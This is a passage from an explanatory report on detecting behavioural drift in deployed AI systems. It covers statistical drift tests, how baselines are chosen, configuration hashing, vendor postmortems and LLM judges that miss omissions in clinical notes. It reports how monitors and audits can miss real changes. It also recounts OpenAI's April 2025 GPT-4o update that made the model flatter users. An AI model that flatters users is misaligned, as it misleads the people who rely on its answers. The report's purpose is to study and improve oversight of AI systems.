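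*Who Drifted* more directly compares its e-process with a Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM. The e-process kept false alarms within the chosen limit without calibration data and detected every drift that was detectable within its budget of observations. The Page–Hinkley test also stayed within the limit once calibrated, but it missed a subtle shift towards lenient scoring. The researchers knew when each change began, which was necessary to measure the delay in detecting it, so these results do not show how either test would perform on drift that arises unnoticed in a working system.

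### Testing features together

Suppose the bank's assistant reverses the pattern it had at approval and now recommends A to only 20% of customers who want instant access and to 80% of the rest. If half the customers still want instant access, A still makes up half of all recommendations. A *marginal* test, which checks each of these two shares separately, will find no change. A *joint* test checks combinations of features, so it can detect that the link between customers' needs and the assistant's advice has reversed.

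Pullu and colleagues compared joint tests with tests of single features on 20 artificial data streams from five families. In each stream, the relationship between the features and a label changed but the features themselves did not. Joint tests based on random projections or on similarity between rows detected the change in every family. Tests of single features missed it in four families and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in the program that generated the data. Pullu and colleagues caution that the joint tests may have benefited from a change in the label's frequency as well as from the changed relationship.

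The researchers then added drift to the Trendyol table. They left the product data unchanged and added an artificial label that followed one rule at first and later partly followed another. The best test, a fast version of *maximum mean discrepancy*, checks whether rows from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble rows from the other period. When the drift changed between 5% and 10% of labels, this test flagged 80.4% of the affected batches and 3.2% of the others. When the drift changed less than 0.6% of labels, it flagged none of the affected batches.

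Simply counting positive labels might have worked better on the weak drift. The first rule labels about 22% of rows positive and the second about 45%, so the weak drift would have raised the overall share to about 22.6% at its peak. In a reference sample of 100,000 rows, random error in that share is only about 0.13 percentage points. A count should therefore have shown the rise, unless the share also varied naturally from batch to batch. A joint test can detect many kinds of change, but it may be less sensitive than a marginal test that happens to measure the quantity that changed.

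In the Trendyol data, every test's statistic also jumped in one batch before the artificial drift began. The best test's score was about 20 times its average for that period. Pullu and colleagues attribute the jump to a difference in daytime traffic. They used this batch, among others, to set the alarm threshold, and it largely determined where the threshold fell.

### Turning text into numbers

All these methods need numbers or categories. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, notes that the usual drift tools assume structured inputs and simple numerical outputs, whereas agents produce natural language and make sequences of decisions. Comparing wording alone can miss a change in meaning, because two paragraphs can give opposite advice in nearly the same words. To monitor the assistant's explanations, the bank must first record something countable about each one, such as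 whether it mentions the withdrawal fee.

That conversion introduces errors. If a program mislabels 10% of explanations, a rise from 50% to 55% in the share that mention the fee will look like a rise from 50% to 54%, and the bank will need about 56% more conversations to detect it. If the program itself changes, the bank may see drift even if the assistant has stayed the same.

Pandey sorts outputs into categories and measures how varied they are. One measure is *normalised entropy*:

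*H* = −(1/log *K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log *p*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of outputs in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. The result is 1 if the outputs are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one category. In a simulated test, Pandey generated 100 outputs for each of five weeks and reduced the number of categories from 20 to 8 and then to 3.

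| Week | Categories | Entropy as reported | Entropy with *K* fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The reported entropy is higher in week 4 than in week 1, although 12 of the 20 categories have disappeared. These figures are only possible if *K* was the number of categories still in use each week. The last column recalculates them with *K* fixed at its original value, which makes the collapse obvious. Pandey's second measure, the number of distinct categories divided by the number of outputs, did fall immediately, from 0.200 to 0.080. The simulated accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, but Pandey set it to that range, so the test does not show that accuracy would stay stable during a real collapse.

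Pandey also describes cases from production, including a recommendation system that had been repetitive for one to two weeks before anyone confirmed it. These reports of observed drift come without measurements that a reader could check. Monitoring entropy would also miss some changes. If the bank's assistant moved from 70% A to 70% B, its entropy would stay the same.

### Drift in the meaning of text

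Another approach is to convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. *Recursive Governance* proposes this for an agent's written reasoning. It averages the embeddings from the time of approval and, separately, the latest 100. The statistic is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.

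The paper is most useful on how to set the threshold. For its riskiest agents, the monitor compares a baseline of 500 samples with 100 new ones. To match this comparison, calibration should repeatedly draw random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline, record the distance between them, and set the threshold so that only 5% of distances exceed it. Splitting the baseline into random halves of 250 would set the threshold too low, because an average of 100 samples is noisier than an average of 250. The relevant variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012, in the real comparison, but only 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, for the halves. Ordinary distances would therefore be about 1.5 times as large as those used to set the threshold. Because each embedding contains 128 numbers, the distances cluster closely around their average, and this error is enough to flag roughly 90% of unchanged agents.

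With this correction, the monitor flagged all seven simulated agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. The simulation used random numbers as embeddings, with no language model or text, and the injected drift was large, producing scores between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. Ten agents without drift are also too few to measure false alarms well, because even if the true false-alarm rates were twice the intended ones, the chance of seeing none would be more than one in four. The paper acknowledges that real outputs may vary more than the baseline does, or depend on one another, in which case its thresholds could be too low.

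### Rath's simulated agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives unusually specific figures for how soon AI agents drift and how much damage this does, based on 847 simulated workflows in which several agents work together on business tasks. Rath combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfectly stable. The measures include how similar the outputs are in meaning, which tools the agents use, how often the agents agree, and how often a person has to intervene. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as its baseline and calculates the index over a rolling window of 50 interactions.

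The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows that drifted succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative difference of 42%. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task.

Rath says the simulated agents modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, but gives no rule for how their behaviour changed and no measurements from real agents to support one. The speed and severity of the drift may therefore simply reflect the settings Rath chose. Some of the damage also follows from how the index is defined. It includes the rate of human intervention, so workflows with low scores will tend to have more interventions.

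The median of 73 is also not a detection delay, because Rath's alarm rule requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three consecutive windows, which is stricter than falling below 0.85 once. The paper does not report how long that rule took to raise an alarm, or how often it would raise one for agents that had not changed.

Other researchers have nevertheless used the figures as evidence about real systems. Marín and Chaudhary argue that agents without adaptive oversight will break a safety limit within hundreds of operations of first showing signs of trouble. To support this, they cite Rath's median of 73 interactions and 42% fall. They say that Rath simulated the workflows, but they present the figures under the heading "Anchoring to observed data."

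## Choosing the baseline and recognising authorised change

A drift monitor measures how far outputs have moved from a baseline, so you need to know where the baseline came from to interpret its alarm. If the bank's assistant recommends A to 70% of customers, its outputs have moved far from the even split at approval, but they haven't moved since last month if the share was already 70% then. The bank also needs to know whether anyone approved the change.

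### Frozen and rolling baselines

A *frozen baseline* stays as it was on the day of approval. A *rolling baseline* moves forward with time, for example when the bank compares each month with the month before.

Suppose A's share rises by one percentage point a month, from 50% to 70% over 20 months, and the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a month. The difference between two months' shares has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone. If the bank accepts a false alarm in 1% of months, it has to set the alarm threshold at about 5.8 points. With a rolling baseline, the true difference is always one point, so the chance of an alarm in any month is only about 2%. With a frozen baseline, the true difference grows every month, so the bank will probably get an alarm within six months.

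A rolling baseline can reveal only the drift that occurs within its lag. If the bank compared each month with the same month a year earlier, the difference would reach 12 points, and seasonal changes would largely cancel out. But a year after the drift stopped, the difference would return to zero. Fernandez's comparison detector had the same weakness, because its score fell as drifted behaviour entered its reference.

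A frozen baseline causes problems when the bank intentionally changes how the assistant should behave. Suppose its product committee approves an instruction that should raise A's share to 70%. A monitor that still uses a 50% baseline will raise an alarm every month, so staff may stop reading the alarms and miss a further rise to 85%. The alarms will also stop if the assistant later slips back to 50%, even though this goes against the committee's instruction.

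| Baseline | Slow, unapproved rise from 50% to 70% | Approved jump to 70% | Sudden, unapproved return to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at approval | Alarm | Alarm every month | No alarm |
| Previous month | Probably no alarm | One alarm | One alarm |
| Frozen, but reset after each approved change | Alarm | No alarm if the share is 70% as expected | Alarm |

### Resetting the baseline after a revision

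Li and colleagues treat an authorised revision of a system's goal as a new reference and measure later drift from it. They distinguish a revision from a clarification, which only explains what someone already intended. If the committee rewrites an instruction to make its original meaning clearer, the bank has no reason to change the baseline. If the committee decides to favour A, the bank should change the baseline from 50% to 70% and reset any running total, such as a CUSUM, to zero.

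It is safer to write down the expected effect of a change before the release, and then reset only the measures that the committee meant to change, than to use the first month's results as the new baseline. Suppose the committee expects the assistant to recommend A to 70% of customers, but in the first month it recommends A to 82% and mentions the withdrawal fee less often. If the bank adopted that month as its baseline, it would be accepting 12 percentage points that nobody approved, along with fewer fee warnings. If it reset only the intended measures, the baseline for fee warnings would stay where it was.

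Small revisions can also add up. Ten approved increases of two points each would raise A's share from 50% to 70%, although nobody considered a 20-point rise. The bank can catch this by keeping the original baseline and comparing it with current behaviour from time to time.

The record of a revision should include what changed, who approved it and what effect they expected. *KYA* stores each version of an agent's definition in a history that users can add to but not alter. Restoring an old version creates a new entry, so the history still shows that the agent ran on the version that was withdrawn. Each entry includes both when the change reportedly happened and when the database stored it. If a drift alarm sounds on 15 March, and on 20 March someone enters a change dated 1 March, a reviewer can see the delay and ask about it.

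### Configuration and behaviour

*KYA* detects edits to an agent's definition by hashing it. A program writes the chosen settings in a standard form, leaving out counters and timestamps because they change even when the definition does not. It then applies SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint. If the fingerprint differs from the approved one, the program retrieves the approved definition, lists the settings that differ and flags them for an operator to review.

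Any edit changes the fingerprint, so correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt triggers the same review as reversing an instruction. The detector also covers only the settings on its list. The paper gives their number as 18 but names 19, and these don't include the model's sampling temperature (how randomly it chooses words) or reasoning effort (how long it works on a problem before answering).

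An agent's behaviour can change while its fingerprint stays the same. *KYA* gives the example of an agent whose definition provides for some human involvement but which acts alone 90% of the time. The fingerprint wouldn't show this, so the design separately records how much human involvement there was in each run and compares it with the definition.

The bank can test for changes in behaviour by keeping a few hundred customer questions from the time of approval and putting them to the assistant again each week. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the answers can't be due to a change in the customers. If the answers change but the fingerprint doesn't, the bank should check things the fingerprint doesn't cover, such as the provider's model or the documents the assistant retrieves. The test won't reveal drift on kinds of question that customers started asking after approval.

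### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT‑4o sycophantic, shows how a company can approve a change without approving its effects. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI later suggested that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

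OpenAI also used thumbs ratings, among other measures, to compare the new model with the old one before release. If users tend to reward agreeable replies, the same bias could have affected both the training and the comparison. When it decided to release the model, OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive signals than to its expert testers' doubts.

OpenAI learned of the problem after the release, from user feedback and internal signals. It first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. It has since said it will block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is qualitative and other measures look good. Its account includes no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

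### Anthropic's degraded responses

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third, caused by a compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions), sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

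The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one request go to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback.

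An average can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 5% of normal replies and 50% of replies from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises only to 5.4%. Anthropic would need about 23,000 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the complaint rate would be about 12%, and about 80 replies would be enough. In either case, comparing complaint rates between types of server would reveal the difference quickly, but only if someone thought to group the replies that way.

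Anthropic had a record of the change on 29 August but did not immediately connect it with the jump in complaints that day. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces new complaints to three changes. Anthropic did not initially link any of them to a problem through its evaluations. One change was a system-prompt instruction to keep replies short, which had passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

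Another of the three was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make replies faster, knowing from its tests that this slightly reduced their quality, and told users about the change. It reversed the decision after about a month because users preferred better answers. This was not drift, because Anthropic had approved both the change and its expected effect, but a comparison with the old baseline would still have measured the loss in quality.

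The table compares these changes with what *KYA*'s hash could detect, judging by its list of settings.

| Change | Intended effect | Unwanted effect | Would the hash change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | More intuitive personality | Flattery | No, if the model keeps its name |
| New distribution of requests, August 2025 | Balanced load on servers | More requests on the wrong servers | No |
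| New word-selection code, August 2025 | Better selection of words | Likeliest word sometimes missing | No |
| Lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | Faster replies | Poorer answers | Only if someone adds the setting to the list |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, March 2026 | Cheaper to resume a session | Reasoning lost at every later turn | No |
| Length limits in the system prompt, April 2026 | Shorter replies | Poorer code | Yes |

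Both companies wrote their own accounts, which describe only problems that somebody noticed. The accounts are good evidence that established tests can miss a real change, but they can't show how often this happens.

### Questions that records cannot settle

A fuller record would help with many of these problems, but some questions about drift have no answer in any record the system keeps. As Li and colleagues showed, a monitor that reads only the record cannot be right about two runs with identical records if the system drifted in only one. Their result has two premises:

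- A1: Such a pair of runs is possible for the system in question.
- A2: The monitor's verdict depends only on the internal record and the monitor's own fixed settings.

The internal record contains every input, state, output and log that the system can read.

As an example of how A1 could hold at the bank, suppose the assistant aims to recommend whichever account pays more, and it looks up the rates at a fixed network address. In one run, A pays 3% and B pays 2%, and the address returns those rates. In the other, A pays 2% and B pays 3%, but the address still returns the old rates. The assistant recommends A both times, and its logs are identical.

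The proof is sound but short, and whether it applies in practice depends on A1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that A1 has to be established for each deployment. A1 fails for the rule that the assistant may name only A or B, because the output alone shows whether the assistant followed it. A1 would also fail in the interest-rate example if the record included a trustworthy, dated signature for the current table, because the two runs would then leave different records.

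A2 rules out a monitor that can consult anything else. A program that compares the rates with the finance department's own list can tell the two runs apart, but a second copy of the old table would not help. The proof also covers only monitors that must be right every time. If the address returns an old table once in 1,000 runs, a monitor that always reports "no drift" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every real case.

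The paper's title calls human judgement a "structural requirement", but this doesn't follow from the proof, because a program could supply the outside information. The requirement comes from the separate premise that the systems serve human purposes and that an authorised person or institution sets their goals.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Sometimes the missing information arrives weeks or months later. A bank may approve a card payment today and learn that it was fraudulent only when the customer reads a statement. Until then, the bank can monitor only *proxies*, which are substitutes for the outcome, such as transaction features or the model's scores.

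Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a set of proxies on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before outcomes arrived. The proxies always detected *covariate drift*, a change in the transactions' features, but missed *concept drift*, a change in how those features relate to fraud, when the features themselves stayed the same.

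No proxy computed from the features alone can detect a change that leaves the distribution of the features the same. An unchanged model calculates its scores from those features, so the distribution of scores stays the same too. Suppose a bank's model approves 500 small gift-card purchases a day, of which 1% are fraudulent. Thieves then learn to imitate ordinary buyers, and the fraudulent share rises to 10% while the number and appearance of the purchases stay the same. The bank now approves 50 frauds a day instead of 5. If outcomes arrive after 60 days, the bank will have approved about 2,700 extra frauds before the first evidence appears.

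Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from the probabilities it assigns to its own predictions. Solozobov points out that this works only while those probabilities match actual outcomes, and that concept drift is likely to make them diverge. The tools then usually overestimate accuracy, just when the bank most needs a correct figure.

Solozobov also scores how well the available evidence supports decisions. By day 60 the score had fallen to 0.242 with concept drift, compared with 0.418 with no drift. But an operator with only the proxies would probably not know which figure applied. The bank could find out sooner by immediately investigating a random sample of purchases. Among 100 gift-card purchases, it would expect about ten frauds instead of one.

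Late outcomes also make a rolling baseline riskier. If the bank moves its baseline forward every month but learns about fraud after two months, the new baseline always covers a period whose outcomes are still largely unknown. A baseline of known quality has to come from a period old enough for the bank to have learned the outcomes.

### Audits that prefer the worse checker

The programs that check outputs also need a baseline. Suppose an explanation from the bank's assistant is acceptable only if it states the withdrawal fee and recommends a suitable account. One program, the fee checker, scores how clearly each explanation states the fee. The bank audits this checker on recent explanations using the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, counting ties as half.

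Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that this result can fall because the assistant has improved. The AUC is a weighted average:

AUC = (1 − *q*) *A*<sub>own</sub> + *q* *A*<sub>cross</sub>

Here *q* is the share of unacceptable explanations that state the fee and fail only because the account is unsuitable. *A*<sub>own</sub> measures how well the checker separates acceptable explanations from those that omit the fee, which is what it is meant to do. *A*<sub>cross</sub> measures how well it separates acceptable explanations from those that state the fee but recommend an unsuitable account.

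A perfect fee checker that only records whether the fee is stated has an *A*<sub>own</sub> of 1. Its *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 0.5, because it gives the same score to every explanation that states the fee. As the assistant learns to state the fee, *q* rises and the perfect checker's AUC falls towards 0.5, the result of guessing. A second checker is worse at noticing missing fees, with an *A*<sub>own</sub> of 0.8, but happens to respond to suitability, with an *A*<sub>cross</sub> of 0.7.

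| *q* | Perfect fee checker | Worse fee checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.705 |

When *q* is above 0.5, the audit ranks the worse checker higher. When *q* is 0.95, an AUC of 0.525 is compatible with every value of *A*<sub>own</sub> from 0 to 1, so we cannot use it to tell how well a checker detects missing fees.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed the fall in practice. In one test, they trained a language model on school mathematics problems and used a checker to judge whether answers were in the required format. The model's success rate per attempt rose from 30% to 65%, while the checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker still identified badly formatted answers with 99.5% accuracy. The audit did not rate a worse checker higher in this test, as the formula predicted, because the format checker judged the other requirement no better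 than chance.

The preference between two checkers reversed in a test on text labelled by emotion, where one requirement was that the text show no annoyance. A specialised checker scored 0.679 at detecting annoyance but 0.442 in the overall audit. A checker that mixed in a second requirement scored 0.570 on annoyance and 0.681 in the audit. The researchers acknowledge that they selected this pair of requirements afterwards to demonstrate the effect, so the test shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

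The reversal is most harmful if the bank acts on it. If the bank retrains the fee checker on recent explanations, hardly any of which omit the fee, the checker may lose the ability to notice an omission. In a preregistered experiment with electrocardiogram data, retraining after such an audit made checkers worse at their task and led to more violations of the requirements. Deliberately keeping examples of the relevant failure prevented the damage.

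Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any existing system combines all the steps that lead to this failure. The bank can avoid it by testing the checker on a fixed set of explanations that omit the fee. This set serves as a frozen baseline for the checker, whereas an audit on recent outputs is a rolling one.

### Finding the cause of a shift

Even with a sound baseline and a reliable alarm, the bank may not be able to tell what caused a change. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that different systems can produce exactly the same outputs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software that runs the model can adjust those probabilities before choosing a word. Let *P*(*w*) be the model's probability for a word *w*, and let *Q*(*w*) be any other distribution that gives zero probability to words the model would never produce. The software can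 turn *P* into *Q* by multiplying each *P*(*w*) by *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*).

Suppose the model would choose A and B equally often. Software that multiplies A's probability by 1.4 and B's by 0.6 will produce 70% A and 30% B. A model retrained to choose A 70% of the time will produce the same split without the software. The bank cannot distinguish the two systems by collecting more recommendations, because any series of recommendations is as likely from one system as from the other.

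Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models, and says the paper shows only what is feasible. But Anthropic's faults of August 2025 show that the software around a model can change its behaviour. Users could see that answers were worse, but could not tell from the answers alone whether Anthropic had altered the model or sent their requests to the wrong servers.

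To narrow down the cause, the bank can rerun its stored questions with the old prompt. If the assistant still recommends A 70% of the time, the new prompt is probably not responsible. To go further, the bank needs information from the provider. Camargo proposes a signed, timestamped record containing fingerprints of the model, the software that adjusts its outputs and the other code that runs it. Such a record would show which component changed between approval and the alarm, though not whether the change was acceptable. Without one, the bank can tell that the assistant now favours A, but not whether the provider changed the model or the software around it.

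## When the required content cannot be listed in advance

Every recommendation names an account, so the bank can see that its assistant now favours A. Omissions are harder to see. An *omission* is the absence of *required content*, which is content an output must include to be acceptable. To find an omission, a program must be able to determine what the output should have included, and how it can do this depends on where the requirement comes from.

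| Where the requirement comes from | Example at the bank | What a program can decide before release |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for every output | A warning about the withdrawal fee | Whether the approved warning is there |
| The source of the individual case | A customer's plan to buy a house in March | Whether each fact on a list is there, with some errors in making the list and recognising the facts |
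| Expert judgement or hindsight | A suggestion that a good adviser would have made | Whether the assistant took the required steps |

A mandatory warning is easy to check when its wording is fixed. The bank can approve one sentence about the withdrawal fee, and a program can always determine whether an explanation contains it. The program still can't determine whether the assistant undermined the warning, for example by adding that the bank rarely charges the fee. If the assistant may word the warning itself, the program also has to recognise paraphrases and will sometimes get them wrong.

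Suppose the assistant writes a summary of each conversation for the bank's files. One summary must mention that the customer is buying a house in March, and another that a daughter manages the customer's money. The bank can't list these facts in advance, but a program could list them from each conversation and compare the summary with that list. The comparison can be exact if customers enter the facts in a form, but if they mention them in passing, a model has to pick out the facts, decide which ones matter and recognise them when the summary words them differently.

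The program also needs to take its list of facts from the right source. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of IEEE, a professional association for engineers, and asked whether IEEE would erase a user's data on request under European law. The model answered yes and explained how to apply, but left out the legal exceptions. It described them when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question. Those exceptions come from the law, so a program that took its list of facts from IEEE's policy alone might have passed the first answer.

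Some required content is not in any document. Suppose a recently widowed customer asks which account pays the most interest. An experienced adviser might suggest that she keep her money accessible until her husband's estate is settled. No bank rule requires that suggestion, it appears nowhere in the conversation, and another adviser might disagree with it.

### Missing lines in poems and code

Most of the evidence concerns facts that a source contains, because researchers can delete a known fact and see whether a model notices. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the items from poems, number sequences and code changes, then asked 14 models to list what was missing. It made the task as easy as possible by giving the models both the complete original and the edited copy. It scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of missing items a model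 found with the share of its answers that were right.

The best model averaged 71.2% but scored only 30.9% on code. An ordinary program that compares two files line by line would find the missing lines almost perfectly. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters because readers are most likely to overlook gaps in a nearly complete output.

The same models were much better at finding text that didn't belong. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores for deleted lines were 56.9% lower on average. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, because a gap leaves nothing to relate to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by an average of 35.7%,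 which supports that explanation, but placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may score much higher. The contrast between added and missing text is the more lasting result, and a later study found the same contrast in medicine.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Developers often check these drafts with a model judge, which reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. In three published audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) tested whether model judges notice omissions.

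The researchers first needed notes they knew were complete. They couldn't rely on clinicians' notes, because each of the 98 they audited differed materially from its transcript. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and repaired each note to match it. They then made copies that each contained a single error, producing 500 pairs of notes. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

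Even deleting a fact was hard, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

They built eight judges by combining three choices:

- The judge checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note, or also looked for missing information.
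- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked it once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

Fox and colleagues compared the judges by how often each one rated the flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

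In practice, a judge sees one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The two yes-or-no judges that looked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge more times and having an optimisation program rewrite the prompt mostly changed how many notes a judge flagged, and did not make it good enough to use.

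The failure on single notes depends partly on the model and its settings. These judges all used one family of models and had no room to reason before answering. When one of them was given room to reason, its score rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on part of the benchmark. A judge from a second family, which had some room to reason, detected about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 3.6% or less. Both families were still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

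### Turning an absence into a list of questions

Detection improved when the researchers stopped asking whether anything was missing and asked about each fact separately. They did this in two ways.

In the pipeline, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The pipeline then drops unsupported and duplicate facts, grades the rest by importance, and checks whether the note contains each one, which usually takes about 38 checks. It flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes.

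The other method puts the whole procedure in a single prompt, written by an optimisation program, with instructions to list the transcript's facts, check each one and give the note a score. When the model was allowed to reason and any score below 10 counted as a flag, the method detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete ones. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact for the clinician.

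The list of facts explains only about a third of the improvement. On part of the benchmark, giving an ordinary judge the list but asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 0.79. How the verdicts are combined also matters. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points, so a threshold on the average misses most omissions. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 2.7 times as many omissions.

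Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but still appears elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. A reader could still miss the fact, because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading. The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement doesn't remove a true one. An operator would have to run another judge alongside it.

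### Notes from commercial products

Fox and colleagues then tried both methods and the best of the eight judges on 261 notes written by three commercial scribes. In a companion study, a panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174.

| Method | Omissions detected in the benchmark | False alarms in the benchmark | Omissions detected in vendors' notes | False alarms in vendors' notes |
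|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds did not transfer to real notes. Each benchmark note had at most one fact deliberately removed, whereas real notes leave out many things, and the pipeline marked about twice as many facts per note as absent in real notes. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed, so the last column gives upper limits. With a new cut-off chosen by the researchers, the single prompt detected 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers did not choose a new cut-off for the pipeline, so nobody has shown that it can keep false alarms below 10% on real notes. Its flags were still informative. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a confirmed omission,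 an automatic comparison of wording suggested that the pipeline had identified the right fact.

The study comes from Composo, which builds evaluation tools commercially and so has an interest in the result. Lead author Sebastian Fox, who works there, designed the study and carried out its main physician checks, including a blinded one that favoured the pipeline in all ten disagreements examined. An independent clinician tested the scale for grading severity, but nobody outside the team has confirmed that clinicians would recognise the benchmark's omissions as failures.

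The benchmark and the pipeline also both start with the same model listing facts from a transcript, which could favour the pipeline. A simpler recipe that used its own prompts and a different model to list the facts separated the pairs about equally well, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Composo released the prompts and the benchmark, so other researchers can repeat that part of the work, but it withheld the vendors' notes.

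### Estimating how often omissions occur

A detector that misses three omissions in four is a poor gate, but it may still be useful for monitoring. Let *d* be the share of notes with omissions that it flags, *a* the share of complete notes that it flags, and *p* the share of all notes that have omissions. The overall flag rate *f* is then:

*f* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*

Rearranging gives the share of notes with omissions:

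*p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*)

Suppose a clinic runs the pipeline on 1,000 notes and it flags 60, or 6%. With the benchmark's rates, *p* is (0.06 − 0.027)/(0.246 − 0.027), or about 15%, so roughly 150 notes have omissions. The pipeline flags about 37 of these and misses the other 113. It also flags about 23 complete notes. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

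The estimate is much less precise than a direct count. With 1,000 notes, chance alone gives it a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, compared with about two for a perfect detector. The clinic would need about nine times as many notes to match the perfect detector's precision.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters more. Fox and colleagues estimated it from only three flags on 112 complete notes, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 7.6%. If the true rate is 0.9%, a flag rate of 6% implies omissions in about 22% of notes. If the true rate is 6%, the clinic may have no omissions at all. The clinic can't determine which rate is right by running the pipeline on more of its own notes.

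If *d* and *a* stay constant, a rise in the flag rate still means a rise in omissions, even if the clinic doesn't know the exact values of *d* and *a*. The clinic can therefore monitor the flag rate with a CUSUM, like any other rate. But if the detector's error rates drift, the calculation can be badly wrong. In each row of this table, the clinic keeps using the benchmark's rates.

| What has happened | True share of notes with omissions | *d* | *a* | Flag rate | Share the clinic calculates |
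|---|---|---|---|---|---|
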